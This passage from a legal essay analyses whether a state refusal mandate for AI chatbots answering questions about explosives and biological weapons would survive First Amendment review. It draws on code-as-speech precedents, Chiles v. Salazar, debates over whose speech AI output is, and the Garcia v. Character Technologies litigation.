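| Anonymous user wants explosives instructions | Protected | Protected unless the company means to help a crime | Doubtful, since some such users are dangerous |
| User has announced an attack | Unprotected | Unprotected if the aim is to help; otherwise unclear | Unprotected |
| Unidentified user wants biological weapons instructions | Unprotected | A fact, though the danger may justify a limit | Probably unprotected |

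The tests differ most over anonymous users. Under a recklessness rule, the company has a reason to refuse because it knows that a few people who send such requests mean harm. Volokh would protect the answer until the company learned something about that particular user's intent.

Under his test, the imagined statute's section on explosives would also be unconstitutional as applied to most users. The section on biological weapons could be constitutional even as applied to a legitimate scientist, provided that it covered only information that substantially helps someone cause mass death. A general question about how a virus spreads would not be covered. No court has adopted this test, but a legislature that wanted to follow it closely would write separate rules for explosives and biological weapons.

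### An audience of one

In the older cases, the size of the audience roughly indicated how much the speaker knew about the listeners. Paladin sold to thousands of strangers, while Arthur taught one man who had explained his plans. A chatbot responds to one person at a time, but it usually has no more information about that person than Paladin had about a mail-order customer.

Volokh compares a shop that sells alcohol to someone it knows is under age with a brewer that ships beer to a college town. The shop breaks the law, but the brewer does not, even though it is sure that minors will drink some of the beer. An AI company is like the brewer when it releases a model, and like the shop when a user reveals a harmful plan. A rule based only on the number of listeners would wrongly treat every conversation like the shop's sale, even when the user has revealed no such plan.

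The private setting strengthens the state's case in one respect. A company can refuse one user and still answer the next, whereas a publisher can only withdraw a chapter from everyone. Refusing a user who has announced an attack therefore leaves other users unaffected. This argument does not justify refusing an anonymous user, because a company that cannot tell him from an innocent person would have to refuse everyone like him. For those users, the policy has much the same effect as removing the chapter.

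Tailoring also makes the answer more useful than a page written for a general audience, because a user can describe a difficulty and ask what went wrong. The same feature makes a chatbot a good tutor for the chemistry student. A long conversation may also reveal a user's plan gradually, and Volokh's test leaves open how strong the signs must be before the company "knows".

### Facts that are already public

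A company might argue that it should be free to repeat anything a user could find in a library. The strongest precedent for this argument is *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989). A sheriff's department in Florida left a police report naming a rape victim in its press room, and a newspaper printed her name, which state law prohibited. Her attacker was still at large, and her mother received calls from a man who threatened to rape the victim again. A jury awarded the victim $100,000, but the Supreme Court reversed the judgment by six votes to three.

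The Court held that a state may punish a newspaper for publishing truthful, lawfully obtained information on a matter of public significance only if the punishment is narrowly tailored to an interest of the highest order. It reasoned that punishing the press for spreading information that is already public is unlikely to achieve much. Volokh similarly argues that a manual banned online soon reappears on other sites.

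*Florida Star* gives only limited support for protecting dangerous information. The government had released the victim's name and could have protected the victim by withholding it, but it has no such control over most bomb-making information. The Court also declined to hold that truthful publication is always protected, and preventing mass murder is plainly an interest of the highest order.

A state could reply with Judge Warren's point that combining scattered facts can be dangerous. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this point in another 1989 case, *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee*. It let the FBI withhold criminal-history summaries because a single compiled file threatens privacy more than records spread across many courthouses. The case shows that "already public" can be a matter of degree, but it concerned what the government must disclose under a statute, so it does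 not establish that a state may punish a private person for compiling facts.

Volokh himself offers evidence that supports the state's case. A would-be bomber wants to be sure that following the instructions won't kill him, and anonymous copies online are often unreliable. Organised groups will find good information regardless of the law, but doubt about quality may discourage an amateur. A chatbot that selected sound sources and corrected the user's mistakes would remove some of that doubt. How much it adds in practice, known as its uplift, has to be measured.

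Some criminal laws already treat availability as a matter of degree. North Dakota punishes people who knowingly give a criminal substantial assistance, and its courts may consider whether the same help was readily and lawfully available elsewhere. New Jersey's Assembly Bill 5090 similarly exempts information available elsewhere in much the same form. That exemption would cover a passage repeated from a textbook, but perhaps not a plan that a chatbot put together from twenty sources.

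On its own, however, the state's argument would also apply to teachers and textbook writers, who select, combine and explain facts too. If added clarity were enough to remove protection, the clearest explanation of why some compounds are unstable would be the easiest to ban. Assembling facts is a better reason for restricting an answer when the speaker also knows of the listener's plan, or when the assembled information could help to kill people on the scale of a biological attack.

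## Instructions treated as tools or conduct

Volokh and Greenawalt treat technical instructions as speech and ask when speech loses its protection. A state could try to avoid that question by arguing that some instructions work like tools and can be restricted like tools. For example, a file that makes a 3D printer produce a gun part has the same effect whether or not anyone reads it. The state's stronger claim would be that such a file is not speech at all, so restricting it requires only a rational basis. Its weaker claim would be that the file is speech, but that a law aimed at what the file does should face only intermediate scrutiny.

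The stronger version is about coverage, meaning whether the First Amendment applies at all. The First Amendment can cover speech without protecting it. In *Rice*, for example, nobody doubted that a murder manual consisted of words, and the parties disputed whether those words fell into an unprotected category.

In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a case about files for printing guns, Judge Krause (2026) compared computer code to navigation charts. Courts have placed such charts outside the First Amendment even though they convey information. She cited a 1991 case in which the Ninth Circuit likened an aeronautical chart to a compass and contrasted it with a book about mushrooms, which it called "pure thought and expression". The law professor Robert Post says charts are treated this way because they invite their users to depend on them. Someone who follows a chatbot's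 recipe line by line depends on it in much the same way. Reliance alone cannot separate a tool from speech, however, because people also depend on a mushroom book when they use it to decide what is safe to eat.

### Encryption, trading software and DVDs

Appeal courts first had to classify computer code when federal export rules required a licence to publish encryption software online. Programmers write human-readable source code, which another program translates into the object code that a computer runs.

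In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit ruled for a professor who wanted to publish the source code of his encryption method. The majority found that encryption source code is expressive as cryptographers use it, because they prefer it for stating their ideas precisely, testing hypotheses and reviewing one another's work. It gave no opinion on object code, because the record contained no evidence that people used it to communicate. The dissenting judge called source code a "building tool" whose ultimate purpose is to encrypt messages. The court later withdrew the decision for a rehearing that never took place, so it is not binding precedent, but judges still discuss its reasoning.

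*Junger v. Daley* (2000) set an easier test. Another professor wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers can use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use a score that most people cannot read. The court considered the code's function only in choosing the level of scrutiny, which was intermediate. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

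The Second Circuit paid more attention to the recipient in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), which concerned software that generated instructions on when to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers promoted it as a system to follow without second-guessing. The court held that instructions used in this mechanical way were not protected speech, because they produced action without engaging the customer's mind or will.

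A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the same court distinguished three audiences for code. A programmer's instructions to a computer are never protected. Protection for what a program communicates to its user depends on whether it engages the user's mind. Clicking a mouse to run the program does not make its function any more like speech. Code that one programmer shares with another is speech, even if it is object code, because the recipient can learn from it. The court still upheld the ban on DVD-unlocking software under intermediate scrutiny because the ban targeted the software's function.

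These tests can lead to different results for the same file. Suppose someone posts the source code of a harmful program and most visitors run it without reading it. The code would be speech under *Junger* because a programmer could learn from it. Under *Bernstein*, a court would want evidence that people in the field use such code to communicate. *Vartuli* would support treating the code as a tool for the visitors who only run it.

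### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed is a Texas company that publishes files for making firearms and components, including the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In July 2018 New Jersey's Attorney General threatened to sue the company unless it stopped publishing printable-gun files for the state's residents. In November the legislature made it a crime to distribute certain "digital instructions" to anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The law covers computer-aided design files, and other code or instructions in the form of a digital model, that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a firearm, magazine or component. Defense Distributed now screens visitors to its website and excludes people in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence.

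The company and a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, challenged the law. After a long dispute over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey, a federal judge in New Jersey dismissed it in 2023 because the complaint did not show that the code was expressive. He told the plaintiffs what information he needed and allowed them to add it, but they appealed without changing the complaint. The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal on 12 February 2026.

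Krause, writing for the court, held that the First Amendment can cover code but that judges cannot assume it does. Anyone who invokes it must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. She rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison with music because a score has no purely functional use, while code can carry out a task without expressing anything. She also borrowed law professor Orin Kerr's example that robbing a bank would be an instructive way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a constitutional right to do it. The example fits someone who releases ransomware better than someone who posts a gun file, because a robbery does harm even if nobody learns from it, while a posted file does no harm until someone prints the gun.

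The plaintiffs argued that their files were information, and that the Supreme Court said in 2011 that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". Krause replied that this remark was not necessary to the Court's decision. A state might cite her reply to argue that written instructions are not automatically speech either. But she relied on the "unique features of code", so her reasoning gives little support to a ban on ordinary prose.

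Instead of a single test, she listed five matters for a court to consider:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how people use it;
- who is communicating through it, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine;
- its purpose;
- what it communicates, if anything.

The complaint did not identify which files the statute restricted. The collection included text files about federal gun laws, which the statute plainly does not cover, and files "concerning" the Liberator that, as far as the court could tell, might have described the pistol's history. The complaint also failed to explain what ideas the printable files conveyed. It asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract", which Krause dismissed as a bare conclusion.

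The plaintiffs alleged that the files do not run by themselves and are "mere information stores", and that design files are not ready to print. If that is true, a user has to do much more than click a mouse. Krause quoted these allegations without explaining why they failed to suggest that people study or work with the files, which is the least satisfying part of her opinion.

She did decide that the statute is not too vague. The plaintiffs objected to the words "may be used", because a file that one programmer can use may be useless to another. She answered that the statute covers a narrow class of files, and that whether it covers a particular file depends on what the file can do, which is a question of fact. The imagined statute on chatbots has no comparable limit on the word "instructions".

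The court did not decide whether the First Amendment covers gun-design files, what level of scrutiny would apply if it does, or whether the law is content-based, overbroad or a prior restraint. Everytown Law's title, *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, therefore overstates the result. Everytown, a gun-control organisation, had filed a brief supporting New Jersey. The ruling ends this lawsuit, but another publisher could bring a more detailed complaint.

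### The petition to the Supreme Court

On 10 April, the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case. In August, Blackman and Flores's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review both the choice of New Jersey as the venue and the new test for code. New Jersey first waived its right to respond, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), No. 26-184. On 24 September the Court requested a response anyway, which suggests some interest but does not predict the outcome. The state filed its opposition on 25 November. As of 2 December, the Court had neither granted nor denied review.

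The Third Circuit considered the Sixth Circuit's reasoning and rejected it, but it is unclear whether the two courts would often reach different results. The professor in *Junger* could probably have satisfied Krause's test, since he had written his code to teach people how computers work. The difference matters more to a publisher whose files people mainly use to make things. Blackman and Flores report that a federal trial court in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's test in *CTRLPew LLC v. Chiu* and refused temporary relief because the challengers had not supplied enough facts for the court to apply it.

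### Talk therapy and the "conduct" label

Seven weeks after the Third Circuit's decision, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) limited states' ability to regulate speech more freely by classifying it as something else. Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking to them. A 2019 state law barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, though it let them offer acceptance and support. The lower courts classed her therapy as professional conduct and upheld the law under rational-basis review.

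The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the state could not turn Chiles's words into conduct by calling them a treatment, because the "First Amendment is no word game." The law also banned physical methods such as electric shocks, to which Chiles did not object, but the test is whether a law restricts speech in the case before the court. In 1971, for example, the Court reversed a man's conviction under a law against disturbing the peace because all he had done was wear a jacket with an offensive slogan about the draft. The justices sent Chiles's case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny. According to the legal news site SCOTUSblog, the Court strongly hinted that the law would fail that test.

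Justice Gorsuch kept two situations in which a law that affects speech can avoid strict scrutiny. A state may restrict speech because it is integral to separate unlawful conduct, and it may regulate conduct for reasons unrelated to any message, as when a ban on outdoor fires happens to stop someone from burning a flag. NetChoice, a technology trade group that challenges laws on online speech, therefore went too far in declaring that the "labeling game" was over.

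The comparison with outdoor fires does not fit a refusal mandate, because the state restricts the chatbot's answer because of what it tells the user. The exception for speech tied to unlawful conduct is more promising. Gorsuch asked whether Chiles's speech had "a close causal connection to some separately unlawful conduct", and found none because her clients could lawfully try to change their own behaviour. Bombing is a crime, so a state could show a close connection when a chatbot helps the user who has announced an attack, but not when it helps the chemistry student, who plans nothing unlawful. Gorsuch's question resembles the first step of Volokh's reading of *Giboney*, and the opinion cites a brief that Volokh filed in the case.

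Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, would have looked at the state's main objective. She thought Colorado was regulating medical treatment and restricted speech only incidentally, because Chiles's treatment consisted of words. Under that approach, a state could argue that it wants to prevent bombings, not suppress chemistry. The majority answered Jackson that governments could use the same reasoning to restrict teaching or protest, which are also activities.

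### Banning a subject and banning a viewpoint

Colorado's law let a counsellor help a gay teenager accept his orientation but not help him try to change it. The Court called this viewpoint discrimination, which is worse than an ordinary content-based restriction because the state favours one side of a debate. A ban on explosives instructions would restrict a subject without taking a side, since it would apply to a pacifist and a militant alike.

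Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote separately that a content-based but viewpoint-neutral law would have raised "a different and more difficult question". She noted that the Court has sometimes relaxed its scrutiny of such laws when there is no realistic possibility that officials are suppressing ideas, citing a 2024 trademark case. A state could argue that a narrow ban on working instructions for weapons poses little risk of suppressing ideas, since a recipe for an explosive does not express an opinion that officials might dislike.

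A state can make this argument but should not expect to win with it. Kagan wrote only for herself and Sotomayor and dealt mainly with healthcare. The majority repeated the general rule that content-based laws face strict scrutiny. It relied on the 2010 decision on material support for terrorist groups, in which the Court applied demanding scrutiny to a ban on training and expert advice because whether the ban applied depended on what the speakers said.

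A subject-based law can also conceal hostility to a viewpoint. Blackman and Flores allege that when New Jersey's governor signed the gun-file law, the Attorney General named Defense Distributed's founder, Cody Wilson, and his supporters, and warned, "we will come after you." A challenger could use the remark as evidence that the state was targeting a movement, though officials concerned only about the files' danger might have said the same. A state's argument would be weaker still if its refusal mandate let chatbots describe bomb-making to condemn it but not to defend armed resistance.

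### Explaining and acting

The cases do not set out a single rule, but they support a distinction between explaining and acting. An explanation has a further effect only if a person understands it and decides to use it. An action changes something without that step, or after a trivial one such as a click. Four AI products fall at different points on the range from explaining to acting.

A written explanation is the easiest output to classify as speech, setting aside the dispute over whether a machine's words have a speaker. When the chemistry student asks why some compounds are unstable, the answer is in ordinary language and useful only if she understands it. All five of Krause's considerations support treating it as expression, and under *Chiles* the state could not change that by calling the answer "technical assistance". A step-by-step recipe is a harder case, because the user might follow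 it as mechanically as the traders in *Vartuli* followed their software. But the user would still have to obtain materials, carry out each step and decide to go on. Treating every such recipe as a tool would also deny First Amendment protection to cookbooks and laboratory manuals. A state has a better chance of restricting the recipe as unprotected speech than of showing that it is not speech.

The same generated code can be a lesson or a tool. A student who asks a chatbot for a short program that shows how encryption works, and then studies it, is using it much as the professors in *Bernstein* and *Junger* intended their code to be used. Someone who asks for ransomware and runs it is using a tool, and Krause wrote that laws against distributing ransomware do not automatically violate the First Amendment. AI makes these cases harder to separate because many people now run generated code without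 reading it, which weakens the assumption that source code is mainly for human readers. A state's safest option would be a law that defines the forbidden program by what it does when it runs and leaves written discussion of security flaws alone.

New Jersey's gun-file law already takes this approach and may apply to AI companies. Its definition of "distribute" includes giving, providing or displaying a file. If a chatbot generated a file for a printable gun component for an unlicensed user in New Jersey, prosecutors could argue that the company had distributed it. No court has considered that argument. A written account of how the Liberator works would apparently fall outside the law, since it is not a digital model.

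An AI agent carries out tasks itself, such as placing orders or operating other software. If an agent buys restricted chemicals for the user who has announced an attack, the purchase is conduct, and a law against unlicensed purchases can apply to it as it would to a person's order. An agent that sends a design to a printer is giving a machine a command, which is unprotected under *Corley*. But agents also write emails and reports. If a state banned agents from "assisting with explosives" and enforced the ban over a background report for the novelist, *Chiles* would require a court to treat the case as one about speech, even if the ban mostly applied to purchases.

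Downloadable model weights are the hardest to classify. They are long lists of numbers that a computer loads, so they look more like object code than an essay. *Junger* gives limited support for protecting them because the court was considering code that programmers could read. *Corley* is more useful to a developer that shares weights with other developers, if those developers can learn something from the numbers. If a state bans the weights because the model will explain explosives to people, its reason for the ban is the content of those explanations. The developer could then cite *Chiles* against a claim that the law is product regulation.

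In the Third Circuit, the developer would first have to show that publishing the weights communicates something. It could give evidence of who downloads them, how researchers study them and what that research reveals about the model. A developer that only asserted that its weights have scientific value would repeat Defense Distributed's mistake.

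## Whether an AI system's answer is speech, and whose

A written explanation of why some compounds are unstable looks like speech whether it comes from a textbook or a chatbot. But a person wrote the textbook, while nobody at the AI company chose the words of the chatbot's answer or read them before the chemistry student did. A company challenging the imagined statute would therefore have to show whose free-speech right the statute violates. It might claim the right itself, as the speaker, and might also rely on the rights of its users, who read the answers and sometimes use them in their own writing.

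No court has recognised a speech right belonging to an AI model. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib mentions two law professors who think existing law does not rule out such a right for sufficiently complex AI. He replies that the Constitution currently protects only human speakers, and does not protect most of those outside the United States. Supporters of strong protection for chatbot answers do not dispute that the model itself lacks speech rights. At a September panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that robots have no First Amendment rights and that the rights belong to users and developers.

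### The company as speaker

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, compare an AI company to a newspaper's owner, who speaks through articles she did not write. The company decides which texts to train on and uses human feedback to change how the model answers. Volokh and his coauthors see no reason why doing this with algorithms should count less as speech than hiring reporters.

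Volokh and colleagues also see two problems with the comparison. First, a company's hiring and budget decisions also influence what it publishes, and presumably the First Amendment does not protect all of those decisions. Second, a model produces many sentences that nobody intended. Another scholar, Dan Burk, likens these sentences to patterns in clouds, which people can find meaningful although nobody meant anything by them. Volokh and colleagues answer that companies, unlike clouds, set out to produce text that people will understand. They still call the company's claim a hard question, especially for answers nobody could have predicted.

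The free-speech group FIRE (2025) is more confident. In a court brief, it compared training a model to a parade organiser's choice of marchers, which the Supreme Court protected in *Hurley* (1995) because it affected the parade's message. A company's choice of training material and feedback also affects what a model tells people, but that influence does not show that a particular answer expresses anything the company thinks.

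In the Lawfare essay *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) argues that models are pure speech and that the expression is in the weights instead of the answers. Choosing training texts is an editorial act, he argues, and the weights store its results. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. He does not think it matters that nobody can read the weights directly, since nobody can read the etchings on a CD either. He concludes that laws restricting the size, development or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny.

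Paradis is much less protective of dangerous answers. He writes that laws against AI systems generating instructions for making illegal drugs or for contract killing "would have doctrinal support", because courts have treated instructions as expressive conduct subject to intermediate scrutiny. But *Rice* relied on the category of speech integral to crime, and *Chiles*, decided two years after his essay, makes it harder for a state to classify words as conduct. A developer fighting a ban on a model could use the essay, but a state could also quote it to defend a refusal mandate.

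### The argument that nobody is speaking

Salib thinks an AI system's answer has no speaker. The designer of a video game can write a story into it, but an AI company builds a model that can express almost anything, including opinions the company would reject. Its engineers do not write the rules that produce an answer and cannot predict the answer in any detail. He compares them to parents, who raise a child but are not speaking when the child speaks. The user is not the speaker either, because people ask questions to get something other than their own thoughts. A corporation's ownership of the model does not change this, because corporations have speech rights only on behalf of the people in them, and none of those people has spoken.

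This describes most chatbot answers well, but it is less accurate for answers about explosives or pathogens, because companies have thought hard about those. OpenAI's training for GPT-5 penalises answers that break a written safety policy. The people who wrote the policy decided what kind of answer the chemistry student should get, although they did not choose its words.

A stricter test would exclude even that answer. Austin and Levy (2025), in *Speech Certainty*, argue that words are a person's speech only if the person knows, when speaking, what the words are. The author of a traditional program writes its rules and can work out what it will do. A machine-learning model derives its own rules from examples and uses them to calculate probabilities, so it always makes some mistakes. A platform that uses one to remove hate speech will still publish some, without knowing where or why. Austin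 and Levy conclude that the First Amendment does not protect the output of such models.

Their test would be easy for a court to apply. A reporter or editor knows each word in a newspaper before it is printed, even if the owner doesn't, while nobody knows a chatbot's answer before it appears. But the test depends only on the speaker, even though a chemistry student learns just as much from an explanation whose wording nobody knew in advance.

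### The user as listener and speaker

For that reason, Volokh and colleagues think the user has a better claim than the company. The Supreme Court has often recognised a right to receive information, sometimes even when the source had no rights of its own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The Court struck down the rule because it violated the addressee's rights, even though the sender was a foreign government. Courts have held that dead people have no constitutional rights, but a ban on reading Aristotle would plainly violate his readers' rights.

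Two advocates have taken up this argument. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, writes that attacks on AI speech are "attacks on *you*", since they assume that citizens cannot judge ideas for themselves. In a longer paper for the think tank TechFreedom, he applies the argument to pending legislation and concludes that most proposals, including broad bans on expert advice from AI, would face strict scrutiny and fail. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, calls the hunt for a human speaker a "misguided side quest". He argues that because courts protect corporate speech, anonymous speech and video games, expression needs only to communicate something to be protected.

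Lyons's examples do not quite prove his point. An anonymous pamphlet still has an author, and people write the lines that video game characters speak. *Lamont* is more helpful because the Court treated the reader's right separately from the sender's, but people had written the propaganda in that case too. The Supreme Court has not yet decided a case about words that no person wrote.

Salib's title is more absolute than his argument, because he accepts that users have rights. He treats listening, and tools that help people speak, as secondary interests. He argues that a law burdening them should face intermediate scrutiny or something weaker, which would leave legislators "significant, but not limitless, discretion". FIRE and Barthold warn that a government not bound by the First Amendment could make chatbots stop criticising officials. But a law requiring that would probably fail even under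 Salib's approach, because intermediate scrutiny requires a government interest unrelated to suppressing speech.

The main disagreement is therefore over how much protection a listener gets when the speaker has none, and the precedents conflict. The rule in *Lamont* only required the addressee to ask for the propaganda, and the Court still found that burden too great. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Court acknowledged that American academics had a right to hear a Belgian Marxist, but let the government refuse him entry because it had given a legitimate reason. *Mandel* concerned immigration, where courts defer heavily to the government, so *Lamont* is the closer precedent for a refusal mandate. A state would answer that *Lamont* protected political argument, not instructions for making a weapon.

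Users can also be speakers. If the novelist asks a chatbot for a realistic scene, edits it and publishes it, she is using the chatbot as a writing tool. Volokh and colleagues compare this to filming the police, which several appeals courts have protected because it lets people tell others what they saw. The argument fits the novelist well but is weak for the anonymous user, who may not intend to write anything.

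### Justice Barrett's question

*Moody*, the 2024 case that made facial challenges harder, is also the Supreme Court's main guidance on algorithms and editorial choice. Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media platforms moderate posts. Writing for the majority, Justice Kagan compared the platforms to traditional editors because they "include and exclude, organize and prioritize" other people's words (quoted in Reason). The Court did not decide whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to a user's past behaviour.

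Justice Barrett joined the opinion but wrote separately about automation. She reasoned that if people decide what to remove and build an algorithm to find it, the algorithm carries out their choice, which the First Amendment protects. She was less sure about a platform that has an AI tool remove "hateful" posts and decide which posts are hateful. In the passage quoted on The Volokh Conspiracy, she asked whether a human being had then made an expressive choice, and suggested that technology "may attenuate the connection" between a removal and a person's judgement.

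Justice Barrett wrote only for herself and did not answer the question. Her opinion still matters because only five justices, including Barrett, supported the whole majority opinion, as SCOTUSblog's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* records. Justices Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch raised similar doubts, according to *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* by EPIC, a privacy group that favours regulating platforms. Barrett's example is also close to an AI company's safety filter, since both use a model to decide which words to block.

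### What the judge in *Garcia* left open

The first judge to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech relied on Barrett's concurrence. Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after allegedly becoming addicted to a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. She sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds.

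In her order of 21 May 2025, Conway let most of the claims proceed and wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage". She faulted the defendants for listing other protected media, such as video games, without explaining how a chatbot resembles them. The order decided a motion to dismiss, on which a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they could support a claim. Conway did not hold that the output is unprotected, and the defendants could have raised the issue again once there was evidence.

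She did allow Character Technologies to assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. The defendants had relied only on that right and had not claimed to be speakers. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests they did this because a company that claims an answer as its own speech will find it harder to deny being the publisher if someone later sues over a defamatory answer. He thinks the strategy gave up some of the defendants' best arguments and confused the judge. He also finds it obvious that strings of words are speech, whoever the speaker is.

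Some accounts overstated the order. Courthouse News reported that Conway had said large language models are not speech, and the Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, announced that the outputs "are not protected speech". AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticised the ruling but described it more accurately, saying that Conway's answer "might be no".

FIRE argued that the order conflicts with other decisions. A California court had blocked a law against deceptive election deepfakes on free-speech grounds, which FIRE took to imply that AI output is speech. But that law restricted distribution, and people who distribute deepfakes are speakers under any theory. FIRE also pointed out that a chatbot cannot defame anyone if its output is not speech. That is a fair objection to Conway's wording, but not to Salib's view, because words can be defamatory even if their source,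 such as a foreigner writing from abroad, has no First Amendment rights.

A defendant cannot automatically appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains. Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal early, but the case ended before any appeals court ruled on the question, leaving only a provisional order from one trial judge. A court filing of 7 January 2026 disclosed a settlement with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court then dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*).

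### A ruling on personalised feeds

No court appears to have decided since then whether a chatbot's answers are speech. The parties in a pending federal case over an attack at Florida State University dispute the question, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

The closest later ruling concerns a California law that requires parental consent before social media platforms show minors feeds based on their personal data. Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked for a preliminary injunction, which Judge Davila denied on 5 August 2026 in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*. The companies had argued that their feeds convey to each user, in effect, "we think you will find this interesting". Davila found that the algorithms only predict what will keep someone watching, and called the result "merely a mirror" of the user's own interests. He reached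 this conclusion even though the companies' employees had designed the systems and set the goals. The companies have appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reported that Davila would not block the law in the meantime.

A state could cite this ruling to argue that human design choices do not by themselves make a system's output expressive. But unlike a feed, which arranges other people's videos, a chatbot produces its own statements, which the user can understand and dispute. Davila also quoted a brief saying that feed algorithms are "blind to the meaning" of what they select. A safety filter, however, has to assess what a question or answer means.

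### Whether careful refusals strengthen the company's claim

If a company's rights depend on how much human judgement went into its model, the most careful companies have the strongest claim against a refusal mandate, and a state might find them the hardest to regulate even though they need it least. Volokh and colleagues think that when people meticulously adjust a model to reflect their views, its answers may well convey those people's ideas. Barthold counts filters and guardrails among the choices that the First Amendment protects.

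Suppose one company writes a detailed policy on explosives and regularly tests its model against it. The model explains why compounds are unstable but withholds working instructions. Another company releases a model with no safeguards. If the state orders both to refuse every question about explosives, the first company can show that the state has overruled its considered judgement about what to tell the chemistry student. The second can't show that, but it could argue that answering everything was its editorial choice. *Hurley* gives that argument some support, because the Court protected the parade organisers even though they had been lenient about whom they admitted. But a judge who shared Barrett's doubts might not accept that the company had made a choice.

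The careful company can challenge the state's rule only where it differs from the company's own policy, as with the answer to the student, so the company's advantage is smaller than it looks. That difference can still be large. A statute requiring the strict biology filter that Anthropic launched in June 2026 would have overridden Anthropic's decision to relax the filter in August.

The claim also fits a law forcing chatbots to answer questions better than it fits a refusal mandate. Florida and Texas wanted platforms to carry posts that the platforms had chosen to remove, and a law forcing answers would interfere with a company's refusals in the same way. A refusal mandate interferes with its answers, which courts might protect less. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) complains that Davila's ruling protects a platform's decision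 to block a post but not its decision to recommend one. If judges extended that distinction to chatbots, they would protect refusals but not the answers that a company fighting a refusal mandate needs protected.

How the company enforces its policy also matters. The filter resembles the algorithm that Barrett would protect if the company's staff define the forbidden categories and check the filter's decisions against them, but it resembles the one she doubted if they only tell a model to refuse anything "dangerous". Austin and Levy would presumably reject a claim to protection in either case, because nobody can foresee a filter's mistakes.

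Finally, a company that claims to be the speaker would find it harder to disown a false or harmful answer. The documents that prove its editorial care would also show how much it knew about dangerous requests, and that knowledge matters in an aiding-and-abetting case.

The user's right to receive an answer, however, does not depend on how anyone trained the model. Conway let Character Technologies rely on that right without claiming to be a speaker, and a company with no safeguards could try the same argument. The paradox is therefore a serious problem for a state only if courts base protection on the company's rights instead of the user's.

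### What each view means for a refusal mandate

The table applies these views to the imagined statute.

| View | Whose right | Likely test | Consequence for the statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company speaks (FIRE) | The company's, alongside the user's | Strict scrutiny, because the law singles out a subject | Probably invalid for the student and the novelist |
| The weights are speech (Paradis) | The developer's | Strict for limits on models, milder for limits on instructions | Might survive, but a ban on releasing a model probably would not |
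| The user has a full right to listen (Volokh and colleagues, Barthold, Lyons) | Mainly the user's | The same as for human speech, so usually strict scrutiny | Probably invalid for the student and the novelist, however the company trained its model |
| The user has a weaker right (Salib) | The user's | Intermediate scrutiny or less | Could survive if it does not block much more than necessary |
| Nobody knew the words in advance (Austin and Levy) | Nobody's, as speaker | Rational basis | Valid, unless a court protects listeners separately |

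The user who has announced an attack gains little from any of these views. Even if the answer counts as the company's speech, a state can argue that knowingly helping him is integral to his crime. The views differ most over the student, the novelist and the anonymous user. Even on Salib's view, a state would have to explain why it needed to block the student's question.

A legislature cannot know which view the courts will adopt, so the cautious course is to write a law that could survive strict scrutiny. Salib objects that a law that narrow will prevent fewer disasters. The objection is weak for explosives, because instructions have been easy to find for decades and blocking the student's question would stop few bombers. It is much stronger for biological weapons, where a single failure could kill a great many people, but a narrow law also has its best chance of surviving strict scrutiny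 there.

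## Lawsuits and investigations over chatbot answers before violence

A state can push AI companies to refuse dangerous questions without passing a law that requires refusal. If a court orders a company to pay damages because its chatbot answered certain questions before a shooting, that company and its competitors have a strong reason to withhold similar answers.

The First Amendment limits such awards because the court imposing them is part of the government. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) sets out FIRE's view of these lawsuits and traces the rule to *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). In that case, an Alabama jury had awarded a public official $500,000 over factual errors in a newspaper advertisement. Alabama argued that the First Amendment did not apply to a dispute between private parties, and the Supreme Court disagreed.

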